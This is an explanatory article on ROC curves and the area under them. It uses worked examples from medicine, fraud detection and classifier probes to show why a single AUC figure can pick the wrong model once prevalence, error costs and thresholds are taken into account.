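# Why AUC and Other Single-Number Metrics Can Select the Wrong Classifier

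## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and honest payments, or scans with and without a tumour. Most classifiers give each case a score, and the people who deploy one choose the threshold above which they act. People often compare models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed model usually runs at only one. A team can therefore pick the model with the higher AUC and find that it catches fewer fraudulent payments or tumours than its rival at the false-alarm rate the team can tolerate.

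### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives each case a number called a score. A higher score means the case is more likely to be positive, where "positive" is the class the user is looking for. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that the score need not be a probability. The classifier flags a case as positive when its score is above a cutoff called the threshold, so moving the threshold can change a case's label without changing its score.

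Errors arise because the scores of the two classes overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, using the pressure inside the eye as the score. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A threshold of 30 misses the diseased eyes below it and raises a false alarm for the healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch every diseased eye but raise a false alarm for every healthy eye above 10. Raising it to 40 would eliminate false alarms but miss diseased eyes across most of their pressure range.

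Once the threshold is fixed, every case falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table. The table below uses an invented test from *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 140 true positives | 60 false negatives (misses) | 200 |
| Disease absent | 100 false positives (false alarms) | 900 true negatives | 1,000 |
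| Total | 240 | 960 | 1,200 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 140 out of 200, or 0.70. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags, here 100 out of 1,000, or 0.10. Together with the row totals, these two rates determine the whole table, since the miss rate is 1 − TPR and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged, called specificity in medicine, is 1 − FPR.

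Precision is calculated from a column of the table instead of a row. It is the share of flagged cases that are positive, 140 out of 240, or 0.58. People easily confuse it with the FPR because both concern false alarms, but precision is a share of all flagged cases, while the FPR is a share of all negative cases. This test has an FPR of only 10%, but 42% of the patients it flags are healthy. The gap is due to prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive, which is 200 out of 1,200 here, or about 17%. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones five to one, so flagging 10% of them adds 100 false alarms to the 140 sick patients flagged.

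Lowering the threshold can only add flagged cases, so TPR and FPR can only rise or stay the same. For mammography, Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who acts when the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. If she acts at 2% instead, the rates become 0.95 and 0.50. She then finds 15 more cancers per 100 women with cancer and raises 30 more false alarms per 100 women without it. The total numbers depend on prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, a group of 10,000 women contains 100 with cancer, and the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers but raises 2,970 more false alarms.

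### A ROC curve from seven cases

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from highest to lowest. Seven cases are enough to build one by hand. Suppose a classifier gives three positive cases the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negative cases the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold starts above every score, so the classifier flags nothing, and then moves down past one case at a time.

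| Threshold | Newly flagged case | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.85 | positive, 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | positive, 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | negative, 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | positive, 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | negative, 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | negative, 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | negative, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

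The eight pairs form a staircase when plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Each of the three positive cases raises the curve by a third, and each of the four negative cases moves it a quarter to the right. The curve climbs the left edge to a TPR of 0.67, moves right to an FPR of 0.25, climbs to a TPR of 1, and follows the top edge to the right corner. With thousands of cases, the steps are so small that the curve looks smooth.

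Every ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the classifier flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. In the top left corner, the classifier flags every positive and no negatives, which is perfect separation. This classifier's curve misses that corner because one negative case, at 0.7, scores higher than one positive case, at 0.4. If those two scores were swapped, the curve would go straight up and then straight across.

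A useless score produces the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Flagging 30% of cases at random will flag, on average, 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, which gives one point on the diagonal, and other percentages give the rest. Metz explains that an informative test has to lie above the diagonal because a positive decision should be more probable when a case is positive than when it is negative. A curve wholly below the diagonal is still informative, since reversing the order of the scores would move it above the diagonal.

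Only the order of the scores affects the ROC curve. If the top case had scored 0.99 instead of 0.9, or if someone squared all seven scores, the curve would have the same eight points, though at different thresholds. As the threshold falls, TPR and FPR never decrease, but precision can rise or fall. In the table, it drops from 1.00 to 0.67 when the negative at 0.7 is included, then rises to 0.75 with the positive at 0.4. A threshold of 0.50 is a poor choice here for any use, because it gives the same two true positives as 0.75 and adds a false positive.

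A human reader does not produce a numerical score to threshold, and asking a radiologist to re-read every film at several levels of strictness is rarely practical. Metz describes an alternative in which the reader rates each image from 1 (definitely or almost definitely negative) to 5 (definitely or almost definitely positive), and the analyst treats each boundary between ratings as a threshold. In a simulated example with 50 positive and 60 negative cases, counting only the 5s as positive gives a TPR of 0.44 at an FPR of 0.02. Counting the 4s as well gives 0.68 at 0.05, adding the 3s gives 0.78 at 0.18, and adding the 2s gives 0.90 at 0.50. The five ratings yield four points between the corners of the ROC plot, and the analyst draws or fits a curve through them.

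Particle physicists often plot TPR against 1 − FPR instead of FPR. Howard and colleagues describe another version with 1/FPR on the vertical axis, which is useful for comparing models that are already very good. FPRs of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost in the same place on the usual axes, but they are at 100 and 1,000 on the 1/FPR axis.

ROC analysis came out of signal detection theory, which the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021). *The history of the ROC curve* (Huijzer.xyz, 2024) traces the curve under that name to 1953 reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and finds no evidence for the common story that it was used during the Second World War. Medicine adopted the method in the 1960s and machine learning in the 1990s.

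### What changes with prevalence

The TPR is a fraction of the positive cases alone and the FPR a fraction of the negative cases alone, so neither depends on how many there are of each. If we replace each negative case in the seven-case set with ten copies, we have 3 positives and 40 negatives, but the TPR and FPR at every threshold in the table stay the same, and so does the curve. Precision changes, however. At a threshold of 0.35, it falls from 0.75, with three positives and one negative flagged, to 0.23, with three positives and ten negatives flagged.

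Writing π for prevalence, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are true positives, and the denominator adds the share that are false positives. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for phishing-website detectors, gives the same formula and notes that a fixed model's precision always falls as positives become rarer.

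A classifier's precision can change with the share of positive cases even when the model, the threshold and the point on the ROC curve stay the same. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01 and is run on 10,000 cases. If half of them are positive, it flags 3,000 positives and 50 negatives, so its precision is about 98%. If 1% are positive, it flags 60 positives and 99 negatives, so its precision is about 38%.

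The same relation is easier to work with as odds. The ratio of true to false alarms equals the ratio of positive to negative cases multiplied by TPR/FPR. In this example TPR/FPR is 60, so there are 60 true alarms for each false one when the classes are equal, and about 0.6 (60/99) at 1% prevalence. For half the alarms to be true at that prevalence, TPR/FPR would have to reach 99, which at a TPR of 0.60 means an FPR of about 0.006. This is why Metz advises keeping the FPR small when a disease is rare, even if that means a low TPR.

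Treating precision as a fixed property of a detector can produce large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data. In the first two, 100% and 82% of cases were positive, and precision averaged 0.955. In the third, 10.5% were positive, and precision was 0.183. The precision formula, using the third pool's prevalence and TPR and the detector's FPR of 0.361, predicted 0.177. The detector flagged more than a third of all negatives, but the first two pools had too few negatives for this to lower precision much.

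High precision on a test set can hide a high FPR when most of the cases are positive. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that has 90% sensitivity and 90% precision on a test set with 80% positives, but is then used where only 20% of cases are positive. Out of 100 test cases, it flags 72 of the 80 positives, and 90% precision means it also flags 8 of the 20 negatives, so its FPR is 0.40. At the same sensitivity and FPR, it would flag 18 positives and 32 negatives among 100 cases with 20 positives, and its precision would fall to 36%.

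Prevalence can also change which of two models looks usable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studies detectors for AI-generated images. At a prevalence of 1%, one detector would have a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble of several detectors would have a precision of 0.13 because its FPR is 9.4 times higher. By the odds formula, these figures imply that the ensemble's TPR was about 6% higher than the single detector's. The ensemble therefore finds slightly more of the synthetic images, but almost nine in ten of its alarms would be false at that prevalence.

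TPR and FPR are independent of prevalence only if the mix of cases *within* each class stays the same, as Metz notes in a footnote. Suppose a test catches 90% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. Its TPR is 0.82 in a hospital where 80% of the tumours are advanced, but 0.58 in a screening programme where 20% are, even though neither the test nor the threshold has changed. *AI4X Roadmap* adds that age, sex and ancestry can also shift. Moving from a hospital to general screening both lowers the prevalence and changes the mix of tumours, so putting the new prevalence into the formula corrects for only part of the change. Correcting for the rest requires measuring TPR and FPR again on cases like those seen in deployment.

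### Operating points and operating conditions

A classifier's operating point is the pair of FPR and TPR at which it is run. Its ROC curve shows the available operating points, and choosing a threshold selects one of them. The deployment sets the operating condition, which consists of the prevalence, how serious each kind of error is, and any limits, such as the number of alarms staff can check in a day. A change in the operating condition doesn't alter the curve as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same, but it may change which point on the curve is best.

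A single operating point from each of two tests is weak evidence of which test is better. Metz compares the test from the confusion table, which has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10, with another that has a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.04 on the same patients. The second test finds less disease but raises fewer false alarms. It may be an equally good test run at a stricter threshold, in which case both points lie on the same curve and either test could match the other's TPR and FPR at a different threshold, or its whole curve may be lower. To find out, one has to adjust the thresholds until the FPRs are equal and then compare the TPRs.

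Two classifiers that perform equally well at one FPR may differ at another, and a summary of the whole curve, such as the AUC, does not show where they differ. Howard and colleagues point out that the AUC does not indicate which threshold to use, and that one of two classifiers with the same AUC may do better at the threshold that matters, for instance when almost no false positives are acceptable.

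## What the area under the ROC curve measures

The AUC is the area between the ROC curve and the horizontal axis. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so perfect separation gives an area of 1, and a score that carries no information gives 0.5, the area under the diagonal. For the seven-case classifier, the area is made up of two rectangles. The TPR is 2/3 for FPRs from 0 to 0.25 and 1 for FPRs from 0.25 to 1, so the AUC is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.917. The AUC has two exact interpretations, one in terms of pairs of cases and the other as an average TPR.

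### The share of pairs in the right order

Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all four negatives, which accounts for eight pairs. The positive at 0.4 outscores three negatives and scores below the one at 0.7. The classifier therefore ranks 11 of the 12 pairs correctly, and 11/12 is 0.917, the same as the area.

The two numbers agree because each negative case adds one column to the area under the staircase. The column is a quarter wide, and its height is the share of positives that score above that negative. Adding up the columns averages this share over the negatives, and the result is the share of all pairs in which the positive scores higher. With continuous scores the columns become infinitely thin and the sum becomes an integral:

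$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}) = \int P(S_+ > t)\, f_-(t)\, dt = P(S_+ > S_-)$$

Here S₊ is the score of a randomly chosen positive, S₋ is the score of a randomly chosen negative, and f₋ is the density of the negatives' scores. Sameni (2025) works through the same steps in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*.

Ties need one more term. If the third positive had scored 0.7 instead of 0.4, it would tie with the top negative, and any threshold that flagged one would flag the other. The curve would then move up and to the right at once, along a sloping line from (0, 0.67) to (0.25, 1). The triangle under that slope is half of the rectangle that a clear win would have filled, so a tied pair counts as half:

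$$\text{AUC} = P(S_+ > S_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_+ = S_-)$$

The tie would make the AUC 11.5/12, or 0.958.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) is the standard medical reference for this interpretation. In its example, a reader rated the CT scans of 109 neurological patients, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale. Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The paper's counts imply that the reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 pairs, gave both scans the same rating in 310, and rated the normal scan higher in 161. With half credit for ties, the total is 2,642, or 0.893 of the pairs, which is exactly the area under the straight lines joining the reader's ROC points. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. The straight-line area is smaller because five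 categories cannot record all the distinctions a reader could make, and straight lines between a few points fall below a curve that bulges upwards.

Statisticians knew the pair count before anyone connected it with ROC curves. The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon test, checks whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the value from the first group is higher, with ties again counting half, so the AUC is U divided by the total number of pairs. Hanley and McNeil credit the link to a 1975 paper by Bamber and stress that the proof makes no assumption about the shape of either score distribution. They also describe an experiment that measures the AUC directly, as the probability that an observer who sees two images, knowing that exactly one is abnormal, correctly picks the abnormal one.

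Some fields report the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 AUC − 1. It equals twice the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, and runs from 0 for an uninformative score to 1 for perfect separation. It is also the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which for the seven cases is (11 − 1)/12, or 0.833. The Gini coefficient always rises with AUC, so the two rank any set of models identically.

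### An average over false positive rates

Because the FPR runs from 0 to 1, the area under the ROC curve equals the curve's average height, which is the average TPR when every FPR counts equally. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes the AUC as the average sensitivity with all values of specificity equally likely, although he later objects to the error costs that the AUC implies. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the AUC is also the average accuracy on negatives over all levels of accuracy on positives.

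Averaging the TPR equally over all thresholds between 0 and 1 would give a different number from the AUC, although people often loosely describe the AUC as an average over all thresholds. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, for instance, write of its use as a measure "aggregating over decision thresholds". In the seven-case set, the average TPR would be 0.70, because the TPR is 1 for thresholds below 0.4, 2/3 between 0.4 and 0.8, 1/3 between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0 above that. Squaring all the scores would lower this average to 0.54 but leave the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged.

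The AUC weights all FPRs equally, so a range of thresholds counts in proportion to the share of negatives whose scores lie in it. In the seven-case set, no negative has a score between 0.3 and 0.7, so the thresholds in that range add nothing to the area, although they cover 40% of the scale. In most applications the bulk of the negatives have low scores, so low thresholds get most of the weight, even if nobody would use them.

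McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the AUC equals 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. For the seven cases, the FPRs are 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.083 and again give an AUC of 0.917. Baranovski (2026) proves in *One Curve, Different Weights* that the AUC also equals one half plus the average of TPR − FPR, with every share of cases flagged counting equally. The value of TPR − FPR when the top 10% of cases are flagged therefore counts as much as its value when the top 20% or the top 90% are flagged.

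His example shows how these weights can affect the choice of model. A lender scores ten applicants, five of whom will repay, and has money for three loans. One model has an AUC of 0.80, but one of its top three applicants will default. Another has an AUC of 0.72, and its top three will all repay. The first model's AUC is higher because it better orders applicants further down the list, whom the lender will turn away anyway.

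### Models A and B

The same problem is easier to calculate for two invented classifiers. Each has a ROC curve made of two straight line segments, so the point where the segments meet describes the curve.

| | Corner (FPR, TPR) | Area left of the corner | Area right of the corner | AUC | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.20, 0.90) | 0.090 | 0.760 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| Model B | (0.01, 0.60) | 0.003 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.59 |

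Both curves start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 1). The area under each is a triangle to the left of the corner plus a trapezoid to the right. For A, these areas are ½ × 0.20 × 0.90 and 0.80 × (0.90 + 1)/2. Sameni's shortcut for the AUC of such curves is to average sensitivity and specificity at the corner, which gives (0.90 + 0.80)/2 for A and (0.60 + 0.99)/2 for B.

A straight segment of the ROC curve means that, within that band of scores, a higher score doesn't make a case more likely to be positive. Model A in effect sorts cases into two bands, an upper one with 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and a lower one with the rest. Raising the threshold to the middle of the upper band would halve both rates, to a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.10. Flagging a random half of that band would, on average, give the same rates.

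Counting pairs shows where the two areas come from. For A, a random positive falls in the upper band and a random negative in the lower band with probability 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. The reverse happens in 2% of pairs. In the remaining 26%, both cases fall in the same band, where either order is equally likely, so each pair counts as half, for a total of 0.85. For B, 59.4% of pairs are in the right order, 0.4% are in the wrong order, and 40.2% fall in the same band. B puts fewer pairs in the wrong order than A, but its AUC is lower because so many of its pairs fall in the same band. Most of those pairs consist of a missed positive and an ordinary negative, both in B's large lower band.

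The half credit matters a great deal for a test that gives only a yes or a no, because such a test has one real ROC point and the rest of its curve is interpolation. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) examines how that interpolation affects the AUC. Sameni shows that if only one point is known, the area can be anything from sensitivity times specificity up to their sum minus their product. At A's corner, that range is 0.72 to 0.98. The area is lowest if every undecided pair is counted as wrong and highest if every one is counted as right.

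### What a given AUC guarantees at a low false positive rate

The curve is never higher than 1, so the section from an FPR of 0 to an FPR of *a* can contribute at most *a* to the area. If a deployment requires an FPR of at most 1%, only the section up to that FPR matters, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. Model B reaches a TPR of 0.60 in that section, which adds 0.003 to its area, while model A reaches a TPR of 0.045, which adds about 0.0002.

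The same reasoning gives a floor under the TPR. Write TPR(*a*) for the TPR at an FPR of *a*. The curve never falls, so to the left of *a* it is no higher than TPR(*a*), and the area there is at most *a* × TPR(*a*). To the right of *a* the area is at most 1 − *a*. Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\text{TPR}(a) \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{a}$$

At an FPR of 1%, the lower bound on the TPR is zero for an AUC of 0.99, so that AUC guarantees nothing about the TPR. An AUC of 0.995 guarantees only that the TPR is at least one half.

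Suppose 10,000 payments include 100 frauds, and a model gives its 100 highest scores to unusual honest payments, then ranks all the frauds above the other honest payments. Those 100 payments are just over 1% of the 9,900 honest ones, so the AUC is about 0.99. But if the team limits the FPR to 1%, it can accept only 99 false alarms and will catch no fraud. This is an extreme case, and a fragile one, because accepting one more false alarm would let the team lower the threshold enough to catch every fraud.

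Such jumps cannot occur if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never becomes steeper from left to right. On a concave curve, the proportion of positives never falls as the score rises. (Machine learning authors often call these curves convex, and psychologists call them proper.) According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), curves drawn from actual data usually aren't concave, but choosing at random between two thresholds can fill in the dents.

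For concave curves the floor is higher. A concave curve through the point (*a*, TPR(*a*)) has to stay below some straight line through that point. The area under it is largest when it follows the line up to a TPR of 1 and then runs flat, and what remains is to find the best slope. If TPR(*a*) is at least one half, the best line reaches the top at an FPR of 2*a*, and the area is at most 1 − 2*a*(1 − TPR(*a*)). If TPR(*a*) is below one half, that line would start below zero, so the best available line starts at the origin, and the area is at most 1 − *a*/(2 TPR(*a*)). Turning these around gives, for any *a* up to one half,

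$$\text{TPR}(a) \ge \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{2(1-\text{AUC})} & \text{if this is at most } \tfrac12 \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-\text{AUC}}{2a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A formula in Zhang and Mueller's *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* (2005) implicitly uses the same two maximum areas. The formula, which MRC CBU's *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics* reproduces as code, estimates the area from a single point as the midpoint between the smallest and largest areas that a concave curve through the point can have. Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* likewise finds tighter bounds for well-behaved curves than for others.

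The table gives the lowest possible TPR for several values of the AUC.

| AUC | At 1% FPR, any curve | At 1% FPR, concave | At 10% FPR, any curve | At 10% FPR, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

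At an FPR of 10%, a high AUC gives a meaningful guarantee about the true positive rate. At 1%, the AUC must be extremely high to guarantee much. At 0.1%, the gap between the AUC and 1 must be ten times smaller than at 1% for the same guarantee, so an AUC of 0.999 guarantees only what 0.99 does at 1%.

AUC also limits how high the TPR can be at a given FPR *a*. The concave curve with the least area through a point consists of two straight lines, like the curves of A and B, so TPR(*a*) can be at most 2 AUC − 1 + *a*, the Gini coefficient plus *a*. For a concave curve with an AUC of 0.85, the TPR at 1% FPR can lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.71. With an AUC of 0.795, the range is 0.02 to 0.60. Model A is close to the bottom of its range and B is at the top of its own. The ranges overlap almost completely, so a gap of 0.055 in AUC is very weak evidence of which model finds more positives at that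 FPR.

Curves much smoother than these also vary widely. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves. Sameni gives the AUC in that case as

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each class and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fixes only the ratio of the gap between the means to the combined spread. At an AUC of 0.95 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR is 0.50 if both classes have the same spread. If the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives it is 0.75, and if they are half as spread out it is 0.16. An unremarkable difference in spread can thus change the number of positives found more than fourfold without moving the AUC.

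### What the AUC does not depend on

*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that the AUC, like the ROC curve, depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, therefore has no effect on it. A model that gives every patient a tenth of the correct probability of disease has the same AUC as one that gives the correct probability. But a doctor who used the first model to treat patients with a predicted risk above 20% would treat nobody, because its scores never exceed 10%.

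The AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one positive with one negative, however rare positives are. It does not depend on the costs of the two kinds of error either. Hanley and McNeil write that the area describes an imaging system's intrinsic ability to discriminate, and they thought it important to keep this separate from the real mix of patients and the relative costs of errors. That separation is reasonable for someone evaluating a scanner that many hospitals will use in different ways, but a hospital deciding how to use the scanner also needs to consider its patient mix and error costs.

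According to Hand, one attraction of the AUC is that it doesn't depend on a threshold, so two researchers with the same data will get the same AUC without first agreeing on one. But a model with an excellent curve will still perform badly if someone sets its threshold in the wrong place.

The AUC is the right measure when the task is to order a random positive and a random negative, as in the experiment with two images. It also suits researchers who are comparing methods with no particular deployment in mind. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a negative sits directly above a positive in the ranking, swapping the two raises the AUC by the same amount wherever they are (1/12 in the seven-case set). They argue that a metric should behave this way when nobody knows which mistakes will matter. A fraud team that can check 50 payments a day does know which mistakes matter. If a fraud in 51st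 place swaps with a legitimate payment in 50th, the team catches one more fraud. The same swap between 5,001st and 5,000th place gains the team nothing but raises the AUC just as much.

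## How costs, prevalence and limits fix the operating point

A fraud team that knows how common fraud is and what each kind of mistake costs can calculate which point on an ROC curve to use. If the team can't agree on costs, a limit can fix the point instead, such as a maximum FPR or the number of cases staff can review in a day.

### Expected cost and equal-cost lines

A classifier can go wrong on a case in two ways. With probability π(1 − TPR), the case is a positive that it misses, and with probability (1 − π) × FPR, the case is a negative that it flags. Multiplying each probability by the cost of that error gives the expected cost per case:

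$$\text{cost per case} = \pi \, C_{\text{miss}} \,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{false alarm}} \,\text{FPR}$$

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, base their method of choosing classifiers on this formula. It treats correct decisions as having no cost, but they can have one, as when finding a tumour leads to surgery. Flach, in *ROC analysis and evaluation metrics for machine learning*, accounts for this by defining the cost of a miss as the cost of missing a positive minus the cost of catching it, and the cost of a false alarm as the cost of flagging a negative minus the cost of leaving it alone.

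For choosing a point, only the ratio of the two costs matters. Write *r* for the cost ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and measure all costs in false alarms. The points in ROC space with the same cost *k* per case then lie on a straight line:

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \frac{k}{\pi r} + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi r}\,\text{FPR}$$

The slope, (1 − π)/(πr), does not depend on *k*, so all the equal-cost lines for one deployment are parallel. Higher lines have lower costs, so the lowest-cost point on a ROC curve is where the curve meets the highest equal-cost line that reaches it.

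The slope is the minimum gain in TPR needed to justify each unit of extra FPR. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negatives for every positive. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, so one more percentage point of FPR must bring at least five more points of TPR. Curves usually rise that steeply only at their left-hand end. If a miss instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best point is much further to the right. Flach sees no reason to distinguish between prevalence and the cost ratio, because they enter the slope only as a product. Doubling the ratio of positives to negatives moves the best point as far as doubling the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.

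### Model B at three cost ratios

Model B, whose ROC curve has its corner at (0.01, 0.60), classifies 1,000,000 cases, 1% of them positive. A false alarm costs 1. A curve of this shape always has its lowest cost at the corner or at one of the two ends, even if a whole segment between them ties, so we only need to compare operating at the corner, flagging nothing and flagging everything. At the corner, B misses 4,000 of the 10,000 positives and raises 9,900 false alarms.

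| Cost ratio | Slope of equal-cost lines | Flag nothing | Run at (0.01, 0.60) | Flag everything | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10,000 | 13,900 | 990,000 | Flag nothing |
| 20 | 4.95 | 200,000 | 89,900 | 990,000 | Run at the corner |
| 300 | 0.33 | 3,000,000 | 1,209,900 | 990,000 | Flag everything |

At a cost ratio of 1, where a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the 9,900 false alarms at B's corner outweigh the 6,000 positives it catches. At a ratio of 300, the 4,000 misses alone cost as much as 1,200,000 false alarms, which is more than the cost of flagging every negative. The slopes of B's two segments, 60 and 0.40, determine the range of cost ratios over which the corner has the lowest total cost, 1.65 to 245.

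In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) define a classifier's operating range as the conditions under which it beats both trivial policies, which assign every case to the same class. In *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)*, they advise against using a classifier outside that range, since one of the trivial policies would have a lower expected cost. Researchers can easily overlook this. When Drummond and Holte approximately repeated part of a published comparison of cost-sensitive methods on a dataset of sonar signals, two of the comparison's four cost ratios lay outside the operating range of every decision tree they built. At those ratios, the methods being compared all did worse than a trivial policy.

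The prevalence in the formula must be the deployment prevalence, which can differ from that in the training and test data. Drummond and Holte mention a well-known DNA dataset that is half positive, although the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. Suppose someone chose B's operating point on a balanced test set with a cost ratio of 20. The slope would be 1/20, below that of B's flatter segment, so flagging everything would have the lowest cost on the test set. In the deployment above, that policy costs 990,000 instead of 89,900.

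### Thresholds on predicted probabilities

If the scores are calibrated probabilities for the population in which the model will run, nobody needs to draw the curve. Flagging a case with probability *p* of being positive risks a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, and ignoring it risks a miss with probability *p*. Flagging is cheaper when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

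The threshold is 1 − *c*, where the cost share *c* is the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule in terms of the false alarm's share of that sum. For cost ratios of 1, 20 and 300, the thresholds are 50%, 4.8% and 0.33%. Positives make up 38% of the cases in model B's upper band of scores (6,000 of 15,900) and 0.41% of those in its lower band. The rule therefore flags neither band at a ratio of 1, only the upper band at 20, and both at 300, as in the table.

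The rule can fail badly when the probabilities are wrong. Drummond and Holte tried it on the sonar data with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often gives poorly calibrated probabilities. The rule chose good thresholds only in a narrow range of conditions. When positives accounted for less than 20% or more than 70% of the potential cost of errors, it did considerably worse than always predicting the same class. Picking the point with the lowest expected cost on the measured ROC curve avoids the problem, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

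Developers often write the cost as a weighted sum of error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of the FPR and the miss rate, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. The weights correspond to the products (1 − π)C and πC in the cost formula. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is far larger than π, so the formula also gives the FPR a heavy weight unless a miss is enormously more costly than a false alarm.

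### The convex hull of a single curve

A threshold in a dent of the ROC curve is never the cheapest choice. Consider a classifier with three useful thresholds:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.90 |

No combination of prevalence and costs makes the middle threshold the best, even though it catches more positives than the strict one and raises fewer false alarms than the lenient one. Moving from strict to middle adds 0.10 of TPR and 0.20 of FPR, which lowers expected cost only if the equal-cost slope is below 0.5. Moving from lenient to middle gives up 0.30 of TPR to save 0.10 of FPR, which lowers expected cost only if the slope is above 3. The middle threshold is best only if both conditions hold, and no slope satisfies both.

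The convex hull is the upper boundary left after straight lines bridge all such dents. Here it runs from (0, 0) through the strict and lenient points to (1, 1). A classifier can reach any point on one of those lines by choosing at random, for each case, between the thresholds at the line's two ends. If it applies the strict threshold to a random third of the cases and the lenient one to the rest, its FPR is 0.30, the same as at the middle threshold, but its TPR is 0.77 instead of 0.60. Provost and Fawcett prove the general result, in which the probability of using the right-hand threshold is the target point's distance from the left-hand end divided by the line's length.

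Mixing two thresholds never lowers the minimum expected cost. The mixture's expected cost is a weighted average of theirs, so the threshold with the lower expected cost does at least as well. Points below the hull therefore cannot be optimal. A mixture directly above such a point has a lower expected cost, and one of that mixture's two thresholds does at least as well as the mixture.

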